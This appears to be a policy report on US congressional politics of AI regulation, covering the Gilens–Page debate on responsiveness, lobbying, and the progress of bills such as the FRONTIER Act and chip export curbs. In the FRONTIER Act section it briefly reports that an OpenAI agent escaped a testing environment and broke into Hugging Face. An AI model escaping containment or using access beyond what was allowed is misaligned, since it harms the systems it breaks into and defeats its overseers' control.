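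The energy credits for wind and solar power, electric vehicles, home improvements and other uses passed without Republican votes. The 2025 reconciliation law that cut them back was just as partisan, passing the Senate 51–50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie, and the House 218–214, according to Ballotpedia's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. GovTrack calculated that the senators who voted for it represented 44% of the country's population. Some Republicans, including Senator John Curtis of Utah, worried about the businesses and banks that had relied on the credits, and they won a slower phase-out for some of the credits.

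Curry and Lee attribute the reversal to one-party lawmaking, which is plausible, but the two laws differ in other ways. The electoral reform cost very little and governs a procedure that could hurt either party next time. The credits were expensive and served a goal the parties already disagreed on, so Republicans might have cut them even if a few of their own senators had helped write them. The reform is also largely untested, because the only presidential count held under it, in January 2025, followed an election that the loser had conceded.

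Laws passed by one party can also last. Curry and Lee list seven steamrolls since 2009 and say that at least half met sustained opposition and calls for repeal, but the best known, the Affordable Care Act of 2010, has survived many repeal attempts. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) describes how the 2025 law extended another, the Republican tax cuts of 2017. Both laws gave millions of people benefits they would have noticed losing. A duty to test AI models would not, and the companies subject to it would have a lasting reason to want it repealed, so it would probably need support from both parties more than those laws did.

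## Whether laws follow what the public wants

Congress can pass many laws without following the public's wishes. In the best-known study of whose wishes it follows, published in 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded that affluent citizens and organized business groups have substantial influence on federal policy, while average citizens have little or none. If they are right, public worry about AI will do little to produce a law. Many journalists reported the study as proof that the United States is an oligarchy, a claim Gilens and Page didn't make. Critics have since found serious problems with the study's evidence, but they haven't shown that everyone has an equal say.

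### What Gilens and Page measured

Gilens and his assistants collected 1,779 poll questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favored or opposed a specific change in federal policy. They estimated support for each change among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, whom they called affluent. Then they checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

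They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and combined them into an index that gives a mild position half the weight of a strong one. The index takes the logarithm of each side's total before subtracting one from the other, so an eleventh supporter adds less than a second.

Support from each of these three sources predicts adoption when considered alone. Gilens and Page then put all three into one regression, which estimates how much each matters when the others stay constant. Bashir (2015) reprints their coefficients, where a larger number means a stronger link with adoption:

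| Whose preferences | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

In the combined model, a proposal has about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or many average citizens want it. The chance rises from 18% when a fifth of affluent citizens favor it to 45% when four fifths do. Gilens and Page inferred that average citizens get their way mainly when the affluent happen to agree with them.

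The model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Bashir points out that the government adopted 23% of the changes that neither income group favored. If we swap the coefficients of the two income groups, the model predicts almost as many policy changes correctly. Such a weak fit is hard to reconcile with the idea that the affluent dominate policy, though it doesn't prove that the coefficients are wrong, since many other things affect a bill.

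Affluent people often don't get the policy changes they want either. When at least 80% of them favored a change, they got it 52% of the time, compared with 47% for middle-income people at the same level of support. The obstacles that cause gridlock evidently hinder both groups.

### Two groups that nearly always agree

The preferences of middle-income and affluent Americans have a correlation of 0.94 across the 1,779 questions, where 1 would be a perfect match. This makes it hard to tell which group Congress is following.

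Suppose Congress considers 100 proposals, and most middle-income people agree with most affluent people on 90 of them. Even if Congress listened only to the affluent, the middle would get its way on those 90, so we can learn which group Congress follows only from the other ten. Now suppose the affluent win six of the ten. If both groups had equal influence, so that each disagreement was a coin flip, the affluent would win six or more about 38% of the time. If they had a 70% chance of winning each disagreement, they would win six or fewer about 35% of the time. Six wins would therefore be unsurprising in either case.

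A regression also uses differences in the degree of support, such as 60% versus 70%, so it can extract more information from the data. But polls measure these differences imprecisely, and a badly worded question can shift both groups' answers in the same direction. Gilens and Page estimated that such shared errors accounted for 17% of the measured overlap between the groups, and correcting for them lowered the correlation to 0.78. Without the correction, the regression gave results they considered implausible, so their main finding depends heavily on the correction.

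Bashir tried to show by simulation that the method was unreliable. He generated data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, and reported that the method estimated it as near zero more than 20% of the time. Gilens replied that Bashir had discarded about 95% of his simulated datasets and had constructed the outcomes in a way that shrank the coefficients. When Gilens reran the simulation without those steps, the figure fell below 1%.

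This is a good reply to the simulation, but it doesn't settle whether the 17% estimate is right. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) finds that the results are very sensitive to that estimate and argues that the estimate is almost certainly too high.

### Who wins the disagreements

*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, takes a simpler approach to the same data, looking only at the questions on which majorities of the middle and the rich disagreed. The two groups agreed on 89.6% of the questions. On the remaining 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

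The rich did better at changing policy. The government adopted 37% of the proposals that the rich favored and the middle opposed, compared with 26% of those that the middle favored and the rich opposed. The middle won nearly as often overall because it more often defended existing policy, which is easier than changing it.

Of the changes the rich won over the opposition of the middle, 15 were conservative and eight were liberal, including access to the abortion pill RU-486. The middle never won a conservative change that the rich opposed. Branham and colleagues conclude that the rich have somewhat too much influence and that even small advantages can accumulate.

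The rich won 98 of the 185 cases. If the cases were independent, we could be fairly confident that the rich won less than about 60% of such disagreements overall. But the cases aren't entirely independent. Bashir notes that at least nine questions about the trade agreement NAFTA count as separate victories for the rich, although they all concern one decision.

Counting majorities also leaves out how strongly each group feels. In The Monkey Cage's *Economic Inequality and Political Power (Part 1 of 3)* (2012), Gilens argued that differences in how strongly groups support a policy can matter as much as whether their majorities disagree, because a policy with strong support is much more likely to pass than one with weak support. He expected that policy reflecting everyone's preferences equally would include more progressive taxes and stronger regulation of business, but also more prayer in public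 life and less access to abortion.

Enns has argued since 2015 that middle-income Americans receive "coincidental representation". Even if politicians listen only to the affluent, policy ends up roughly where the middle would want it. In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015), Gilens replied that getting what you want is different from having influence. He also found that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle to get policies they strongly favored. In *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015), Enns answered that this finding came from 5.1% of the data, and that treating the two groups equally would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004.

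Enns's answer is reassuring about the past, but Gilens's distinction matters more for a new issue such as AI. People who usually get their way only because their views happen to match those of the affluent have no protection if their interests diverge. That could happen if AI threatens middle-income workers' jobs while raising the value of other people's stocks.

### A paradox in the data

In earlier work, Gilens tried to separate the groups by keeping only the questions on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. He found that policy followed the preferences of the affluent but not those of everyone else. In a 2026 article, Enns argues that this result comes from Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern present within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

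Four imaginary proposals show how this works:

| Who likes the proposal more | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 20% | 40% |
| The affluent | 40% | 50% |
| The poor | 60% | 35% |
| The poor | 80% | 45% |

Within each pair, the proposal with more support among the poor is more likely to be adopted. But a straight line fitted through all four proposals is flat, which makes it look as though the views of the poor make no difference. This happens because the proposals the affluent like more are more likely to be adopted overall, and those proposals have less support among the poor.

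Enns found this pattern in Gilens's data. When he accounted for which group liked each proposal more, estimated responsiveness to people at the 10th income percentile rose from 0.02 in the original analysis to 0.33, while the estimate for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. He also applied Gilens's method to a simulated Congress that responded equally to both groups, and the results wrongly indicated that it ignored the poor.

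This doesn't prove that Congress listens to the poor. When Enns simulated a Congress that followed only the affluent, his corrected method wrongly indicated that this Congress also responded to the poor. He concludes that the groups' preferences are too similar for these data to show which group Congress follows.

Enns therefore compared the public as a whole with interest groups. Their effects are easier to separate because the public's preferences are almost uncorrelated with those of business groups. His coefficients were 3.11 for the general public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-based groups such as unions and the National Rifle Association. The difference between the public and business groups is too small to be statistically reliable. Public opinion seems to matter, but the public includes the affluent, so the result would look much the same if Congress listened mainly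 to them.

In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires ...”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman questioned how much this changes the political conclusion. Proposals that the affluent like more than other people do are still more likely to pass. Enns doubts that this benefits the affluent. In 1986, 17% of affluent people and 6% of poor people supported a cut to Medicare, the health program for older Americans. Most affluent people opposed the cut, so a better chance of passing it would hardly have helped them. Enns's point about unpopular proposals is fair, but the same pattern could help the affluent on proposals that most of them want.

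Neither side's data cover the very rich. Family income at the 90th percentile was about $155,000 in 2022, and Enns notes that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn that much together. Gilens and Page suspected that multimillionaires and billionaires had even more influence. Answers to 13 policy questions in a 2011 survey suggested that the top 2% of earners think much like the top 10%. Enns disputes that the affluent can stand in for the very rich, but he agrees that the very rich probably have more influence.

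Party may matter more than income. *The Party or the Purse?* (Lax, Phillips and Zelizer, 2019) examined partisan bias alongside income in 49 Senate votes from 2001 to 2015 and found that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent.

Overall, the evidence doesn't support the claim that Congress ignores average citizens. It is consistent with the affluent having a moderate advantage, but it provides little information about the influence of billionaires or individual companies, which matter most in AI policy.

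### Why a few companies organize more easily than the public

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why a small group can defeat a much larger one, even when the larger group has more at stake. Everyone in a large group benefits if it succeeds, including members who contributed nothing, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. In a small group, one member may gain enough to justify paying for the whole effort.

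Suppose an AI safety rule would cost five frontier developers $200 million each and benefit 250 million adults by $8 each. The total benefit is $2 billion, twice the total cost. A $10 million lobbying campaign would lower the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points. That would reduce each developer's expected cost by $20 million, so a single developer could profit from funding the entire campaign. Each adult's expected benefit would fall by only 80 cents, too little to justify the time it takes to read about the rule.

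Large groups can overcome this problem if they offer members a separate benefit, such as insurance discounts, or if an existing organization takes up the cause. A visible disaster can also help. MacCleery (2026), in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, recalls working with Congress after the Ford-Firestone tire crisis to create a database to which companies had to report deaths and injuries. But people who want an AI law before a disaster happens can't count on that help in organizing the public.

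Gilens and Page's data fit Olson's argument fairly well. Business groups had nearly twice the estimated influence of mass-based groups, mainly because about twice as many business groups took part in each dispute. Individually, the two kinds of group had about the same influence. When at least one interest group took a side, most groups opposed the change in 55% of cases and favored it in 36%. Because interest groups more often try to block change, the pivots and vetoes that cause gridlock are especially useful to them.

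Industries sometimes want new laws instead of trying to block them. The economist George Stigler argued in the early 1970s that companies often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. Companies can gain this kind of influence, known as regulatory capture, without bribery. They supply officials with information, offer them jobs and help draft laws, and they usually know more about their products than anyone in government does.

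AI policy is a likely target for industry capture because a few companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider suggested that business tends to win when few people are watching. Voters might notice whether Congress passes a testing requirement for frontier models, but very few would notice how the law defines an adequate test. Pollsters rarely ask about such details, so studies based on opinion polls reveal little about them.

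MacCleery, who works for the Latino advocacy organization UnidosUS, believes that the industry has already captured AI policy. She reports that more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked to weaken Colorado's AI Act, and that the act's duty of care, ban on algorithmic discrimination and impact assessments have been removed. Her account shows that the industry lobbied hard and got much of what it wanted, but not how much the lobbying affected the outcome, since legislators may have had their own doubts about the law.

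Frontier developers also disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee funded by AI investors and executives, supports candidates who favor light regulation. Rival groups, one of them partly funded by Anthropic, support candidates who want stricter rules. This makes AI less like Olson's simplest case, in which all the companies want the same thing. But a company that favors regulation may still prefer rules that suit its own products, so the public can't rely on such companies instead of organizing itself.

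### What money buys

The Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision opened the way for super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs raised 3% of all federal campaign money ($93 million) in the 2010 election cycle and 23% ($1.6 billion) in the 2018 cycle. MacCleery cites a *New York Times* analysis which found that 300 billionaires and their families gave more than $3 billion to the 2024 federal elections, or 19% of all contributions.

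Money doesn't reliably win elections. Elon Musk, who controls the frontier developer xAI, spent hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 to help Ken Paxton beat James Talarico in Texas, according to The New Republic, but Talarico won. This one defeat is weak evidence about money in general, because Democrats won both chambers that year and the spending may still have made the race closer. It is also weak evidence about AI policy, because voters had many other reasons to choose between the candidates.

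The evidence is clearer that money buys access. In a field experiment published in 2015, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with an advocacy group that asked congressional offices for meetings. Members of Congress and their senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend when the group revealed that the visitors were donors. Access is valuable on a technical subject like AI because a legislator who hears mostly from developers may sincerely come to share their view of what is practical.

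It is harder to show that money changes votes. The political scientist Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues studied 98 issues before Congress and found only a modest tendency for the side with more resources to win. Even when legislators vote the way their donors want, the donors may be supporting legislators who already agreed with them. Some scholars have also suggested that politicians extract contributions by threatening industries with unwelcome laws.

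Money may have its largest effect on the agenda, because a proposal that no party leader takes up never comes to a vote. MacCleery argues that both parties now depend on the same donors and consider only policies those donors will tolerate. The New Republic predicts that Democrats will be less willing to pursue populist policies because they had to ask billionaires for help against Trump. Both are opinion pieces, and neither tests the claim, which is hard to test because it concerns proposals that nobody made.

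The industry's power in Congress has had limits. Many AI companies wanted a federal ban on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban from a bill. The vote was unusually visible, and Schattschneider would expect business to do worst on such votes.

The industry's influence could still grow. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists that influence among 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. He classes it as reversible, unlike the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, but thinks that it and society's dependence on AI make each other worse. If so, a law that restrains AI companies may be easier to pass now than after most employers have come to rely on their products.

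### Wanting regulation and supporting a bill

Most Americans want AI development to slow down. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. This much agreement is rare in American politics.

However, the poll didn't ask about any particular law, so Gilens would have excluded its question from his data, which covered only specific policy changes. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want safety tests, a pause in development, protection for workers or fewer data centers. Suppose 24% of adults wanted mandatory tests, 20% wanted a pause and 20% wanted limits on data centers, and each group rejected the other two remedies. Together they would make up the 64%, but no bill would have the support of even a quarter of the public. In reality many people would accept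 more than one remedy, so support for some bills is probably much higher, but we can't tell which bills from the 64% figure.

People may also change their minds when they learn about a law's drawbacks. A reader commenting on Gelman's article wrote that voters often tell pollsters they want higher taxes on the rich but vote differently in referendums that would raise them. A testing requirement might lose support if opponents convinced voters that it would delay useful products or help China. It might gain support after a serious accident.

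Voters do act on some concerns about AI. In November 2026 they sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on them. But those voters were deciding a specific question directly, and they expected to live near the buildings. A frontier AI bill would be more technical, its benefits would be harder to see, and voters could influence it only by choosing between candidates who also disagree about taxes, immigration and health care.

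This gives legislators some freedom to satisfy the public's general wish for AI regulation without doing much. A bill that required frontier developers to publish safety policies, but let them decide what the policies contained, could truthfully be called AI regulation. So could a bill that set weak federal rules and overrode stronger state laws. Public concern gives Congress a reason to pass a law but much less guidance on what it should contain, and organized companies have their greatest advantage in shaping those details.

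## What Congress has done about AI in 2025 and 2026

Since January 2025, Congress has passed laws on fake intimate images and on American investment in Chinese AI, but none that requires frontier developers to test their models. Members have written several such bills, but neither the full House nor the full Senate had voted on any of them by early December 2026, about four weeks before the current Congress ends and its unfinished bills expire.

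### What passed

The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Websites must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The Senate passed the bill without a recorded vote, and the House passed it 409 to 2.

Even this bill needed two attempts. In December 2024 congressional leaders put it into a year-end spending package, which collapsed when Trump and Elon Musk attacked it for reasons unrelated to the bill. The bill's sponsors, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, reintroduced it in the next Congress, and it became law about four months later. It had so few opponents that it could pass without being attached to a must-pass bill.

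The law was also easy to agree on because the harm resembles older crimes and Congress didn't have to decide how companies may build models. Civil liberties groups objected that people could use the 48-hour deadline to get lawful speech taken down. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he intended to use the law himself.

Congress passed narrower AI provisions in the annual defense act for fiscal 2026. It told the defense secretary to write a Pentagon-wide policy on secure AI and to train staff to recognize weaknesses in AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions*. It also wrote into law limits on American investment in Chinese technology, including AI systems and chips, and officials have 450 days to carry out the new rules, as Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) explains. The provisions concern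 the military's own software and investment abroad, so American frontier developers had little reason to fight them.

Congress can regulate a new technology in more detail when the industry wants the law. In July 2025 it passed the GENIUS Act on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of tokens and disclose those reserves monthly. The bill lost a cloture vote in May because Democrats who favored the idea wanted changes. After negotiators revised it, the Senate passed it 68 to 30 and the House 308 to 122.

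Trump wanted that law, and so did much of the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PACs had spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections. Banks and customers were wary of an unregulated product, so regulation would help the industry sell it, much as Stigler's theory would suggest. Frontier developers can already sell their products without a federal law, but many of them want Congress to give them relief from state laws. Preemption is therefore the obvious thing to offer them in exchange for binding duties, but it is also what divides Congress most.

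### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans tried to give the companies this relief without imposing any duties in return, by putting a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into the reconciliation bill. The bill passed the House by one vote. To comply with the Byrd rule, Senate Republicans made the ban a condition of receiving federal broadband money. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the rule, allowed the revised version.

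Under reconciliation, Republicans, who held 53 seats, needed no Democratic votes to pass the bill. But if every Democrat voted to remove the ban, only four Republicans had to join them for it to fail. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee first negotiated a compromise with Cruz that shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws protecting children and artists. She then abandoned the compromise and offered an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, with Cruz voting for it.

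Polling suggests that the result matched public opinion. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. However, the senators only had to leave existing policy alone, which is the easiest kind of outcome for the public to get. A better test of responsiveness is whether Congress adopts the regulation that those 65% want, which it has not done in the 17 months since the vote.

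The margin also exaggerates the opposition, because once four Republicans had turned against the ban, it was certain to fail and its remaining supporters had no reason to vote for it. The vote is good evidence that a broad coalition can block something the industry wants, but weak evidence that the same coalition could agree on rules of its own, since some members wanted strict regulation and others mainly wanted to protect their states' powers.

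Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) describes how Trump and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried again that November to pass the ban, this time by adding it to the defense act. Both parties resisted and the negotiators left it out, so Trump turned to an executive order. The ban had now failed twice, even though both attempts used bills that Congress was almost certain to pass.

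### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would impose federal duties on frontier AI developers in exchange for a freeze on state laws about AI development.

The strictest duties applied to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained one of the most powerful models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) lists the main ones:

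- Each company would publish a safety plan explaining how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks.
- Licensed independent auditors would check every six months whether the company was following its plan, with full access to its records, staff and systems.
- Before releasing a model, the company would publish the risks it had assessed, the results and what it had done about them.
- Violations could cost up to $1 million each per day.

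The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a model that helped develop a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or acted without meaningful human oversight.

The draft would have used private auditors to get around the government's shortage of expertise. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argues that they can adapt faster than a federal regulator. State attorneys general would share enforcement, so it would not depend entirely on one administration's willingness to act. That is a sensible precaution. However, companies would hire their own auditors, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Much would depend on how strictly the auditors were supervised by the licensing agency, the Center for AI Standards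 and Innovation, a Commerce Department office whose work with developers is voluntary. The draft would have established the center in law with $100 million a year for three years.

For those three years, states could not have regulated how companies develop models, though they could still have regulated how people use them. The freeze and the transparency and auditing duties would then have expired unless Congress renewed them. Deadlock normally keeps an existing law in force, but because of the expiry date, anyone able to block a renewal could have ended the federal duties.

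The freeze drew most of the opposition. The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, rejected any attempt to restrict the states, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote that technology companies would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. One safety group also thought the federal duties were too weak, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

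Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a split between Democrats who wanted to compromise and those who wanted sweeping regulation. Ted Lieu, who had once led a House AI task force with Obernolte, joined the other heads of a Democratic AI commission in saying that the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. Their commission was preparing policies for a possible Democratic majority, and Democrats had good reason to wait for better terms if they expected to win the election.

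The committee system was another obstacle. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft was split into 11 bills because it could have gone to as many as eight House committees. *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it, including one that would put the federal AI center into law. By mid-September, none had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to recombine the bills for a vote in December.

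### The FRONTIER Act

The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on July 23. Like the draft, it would require developers to publish information about their models and report serious incidents, and would impose fines of up to $1 million. A Commerce Department official would license the organizations that verify the largest developers' compliance, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

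The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power could prevent a disaster, but an administration could also misuse it against a company that had displeased the president. The bill's value therefore depends partly on how easily courts could review a suspension order.

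Its preemption clause was narrower than the draft's. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, still objected to the clause and pointed out that employees would have no channel for reporting violations.

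That July, an OpenAI agent escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which gave the bill's sponsors an argument for moving quickly. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of its Democratic sponsors, pushed for a September markup and for new rules on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Ten members of both parties then asked House leaders to take up AI safeguards immediately (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*). Separately, 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the pre-election recess (Stan 2026, *Action, not vacation*), but he let it start a day early.

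The bill stayed in the Energy and Commerce Committee, and its sponsors' agreement broke down after the election. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a new version that would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she has not released the full text. Lau and colleagues write that the new version would also require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. They cite a report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on.

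Trahan's change should win over many Democrats who disliked the draft, and from January Democrats can pass the bill in the House without Republican votes. But the change takes away most of what the industry stood to gain, since companies would face both the federal rules and any stricter state rules. It also makes it harder to win the four Republican senators the bill would need, let alone Trump's signature.

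The parties may be closer on the duties themselves. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told a conference in September that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside auditing. If he is right, the trade over preemption is the main obstacle. But companies may find it easy to praise audits while the bill is far from passing, and their support could weaken once Congress has to decide what the auditors may demand.

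### Bills that asked for more

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill relies on government testing instead of private auditors. Developers would have to put their most advanced models through a Department of Energy evaluation program before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, whose chair, Ted Cruz, favors light regulation, and it has not reached the Senate floor.

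After helping to defeat the ban on state laws, Blackburn wrote her own plan for a national standard. Her 2026 discussion draft would override some state AI laws but add a duty of care for AI developers and protections for children and artists. It would also repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Widening a bill helps when each addition brings in new supporters, but repealing Section 230 would probably add opponents, because it would give every large website a reason to fight an AI bill.

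The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, goes furthest. It would outlaw AI superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency can protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the abilities that count toward the bill's definition of superintelligence include speeding up AI research and breaking into secured systems without permission. Today's models have done both to some degree, so the ban might cover existing products, depending on how many of the criteria a system must meet.

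The bill has little chance of becoming law while Trump can veto it, but it may still affect what Congress considers moderate. Representative Ro Khanna, one of its co-sponsors, plans a narrower bill that would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat who has not endorsed the wider ban, also wants Congress to consider banning recursive self-improvement.

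### Chip exports and the Nvidia affair

Among AI measures, Congress is closest to passing new restrictions on the chips used to train AI. It came close a year ago with the GAIN AI Act, which would have required American chipmakers to offer their AI chips to domestic buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia, the leading maker, lobbied against the bill with White House support, and negotiators dropped it from the fiscal 2026 defense act. The bill's sponsor, Republican senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million on the campaign against it.

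This year negotiators have agreed to put three bills into the fiscal 2027 defense act, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*:

- The AI Overwatch Act, also Banks's, would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in other countries. Lau and colleagues, writing a few days earlier, described the sales ban as permanent.
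- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, after a period of negotiation with allies whose companies make it.

Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, has faced allegations that it helped restricted Nvidia chips reach China.

The legislative vehicle was the same both years, but the scandal was only one of several changes that could explain the different outcome. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 to 2 in January. Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China, so it had less to lose. Trump has said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips, and Republicans had a reason to settle the terms before Democrats take over. The scandal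 probably mattered most to Republican leaders, who could no longer easily defend Nvidia's assurances.

The bills could still fail. Each needed the approval of several congressional leaders, and the last of them, Senate Banking chair Tim Scott, did not approve until December 3. Both chambers still have to pass the defense act, and in July Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version by denying it 60 votes. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of Brookings said Trump would have to sign almost anything in the act because he wants the military spending. Trump probably would sign it, but he vetoed a defense act in December 2020, and Congress had to override him.

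Even if the restrictions pass, they may not be good policy. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions, which encouraged foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. He fears that chip controls will help the Chinese company Huawei in the same way. His warning about side effects is fair, though advanced AI chips are probably much harder to copy than satellite parts were. The three bills limit who can buy chips and place no safety duties on American developers.

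### Agreement, time or a vehicle

Most of the stalled bills were held up because their supporters could not reach agreement with enough other people, or with the few who could block them.

| Measure | How far it got | What it mainly lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on state AI laws | Passed the House in 2025, removed by the Senate | Agreement |
| GAIN AI Act | Dropped from the fiscal 2026 defense act | Agreement |
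| Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill | Introduced in the Senate | Agreement |
| Blackburn's plan | Discussion draft | Agreement |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in both chambers | Agreement |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | Time, then agreement |
| Bill to put the federal AI center into law | Approved by the House Science Committee | A vehicle |

The FRONTIER Act had only about eight weeks between its introduction and the pre-election recess. House leaders were partly responsible for the lack of time, because they set the schedule and could have kept members in Washington. The bill on the federal AI center is the one that most plausibly lacked only a larger bill to carry it. It is modest, a committee has approved it, and leaders could include it in a larger package if they wanted to.

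### A new caucus and a possible new committee

House members who want to improve these odds launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on November 19. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) calls it the first caucus in Congress to focus on AI safety. A caucus is an informal group that cannot send bills to the floor. This one will promote bipartisan bills and bring developers, officials and independent experts together to brief members quickly after an AI incident, which could help because companies learn of dangers before Congress does. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) lists seven Republicans among its 26 founding members. Democrats would need far more Republican votes than that to override a veto in the new House.

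Senators are arguing about whether to create a more powerful body to handle AI. In a November letter to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates for majority leader, Hickenlooper (2026) proposed a select committee on AI with its own power and resources. He thinks the Senate has achieved too little since 2023, when Schumer set up a bipartisan AI working group. That group's 2024 report recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards, but no major safety law followed.

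Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers. Under his plan, the standing committees would keep working on near-term bills while the joint committee developed proposals that cut across their subjects. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the liberal Center for American Progress also favors a joint committee, because of the danger of automated AI research.

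Leaders of the existing committees are less enthusiastic. Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance chair, wanted to see the details, and Sanders, who will probably lead the health and labor committee, did not endorse the idea. Cruz said taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, although he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk next year. The chairs are protecting their influence, but they also have a practical argument, since a new committee would need months to hire staff while theirs already have bills in progress.

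Democrats chose Schumer on December 1, and he has not said where he stands. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that three days later lawmakers had not settled either the committee question or preemption. A select committee would shorten an AI bill's path only if the Senate let it send bills straight to the floor.

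## What agencies can do with the laws they already have

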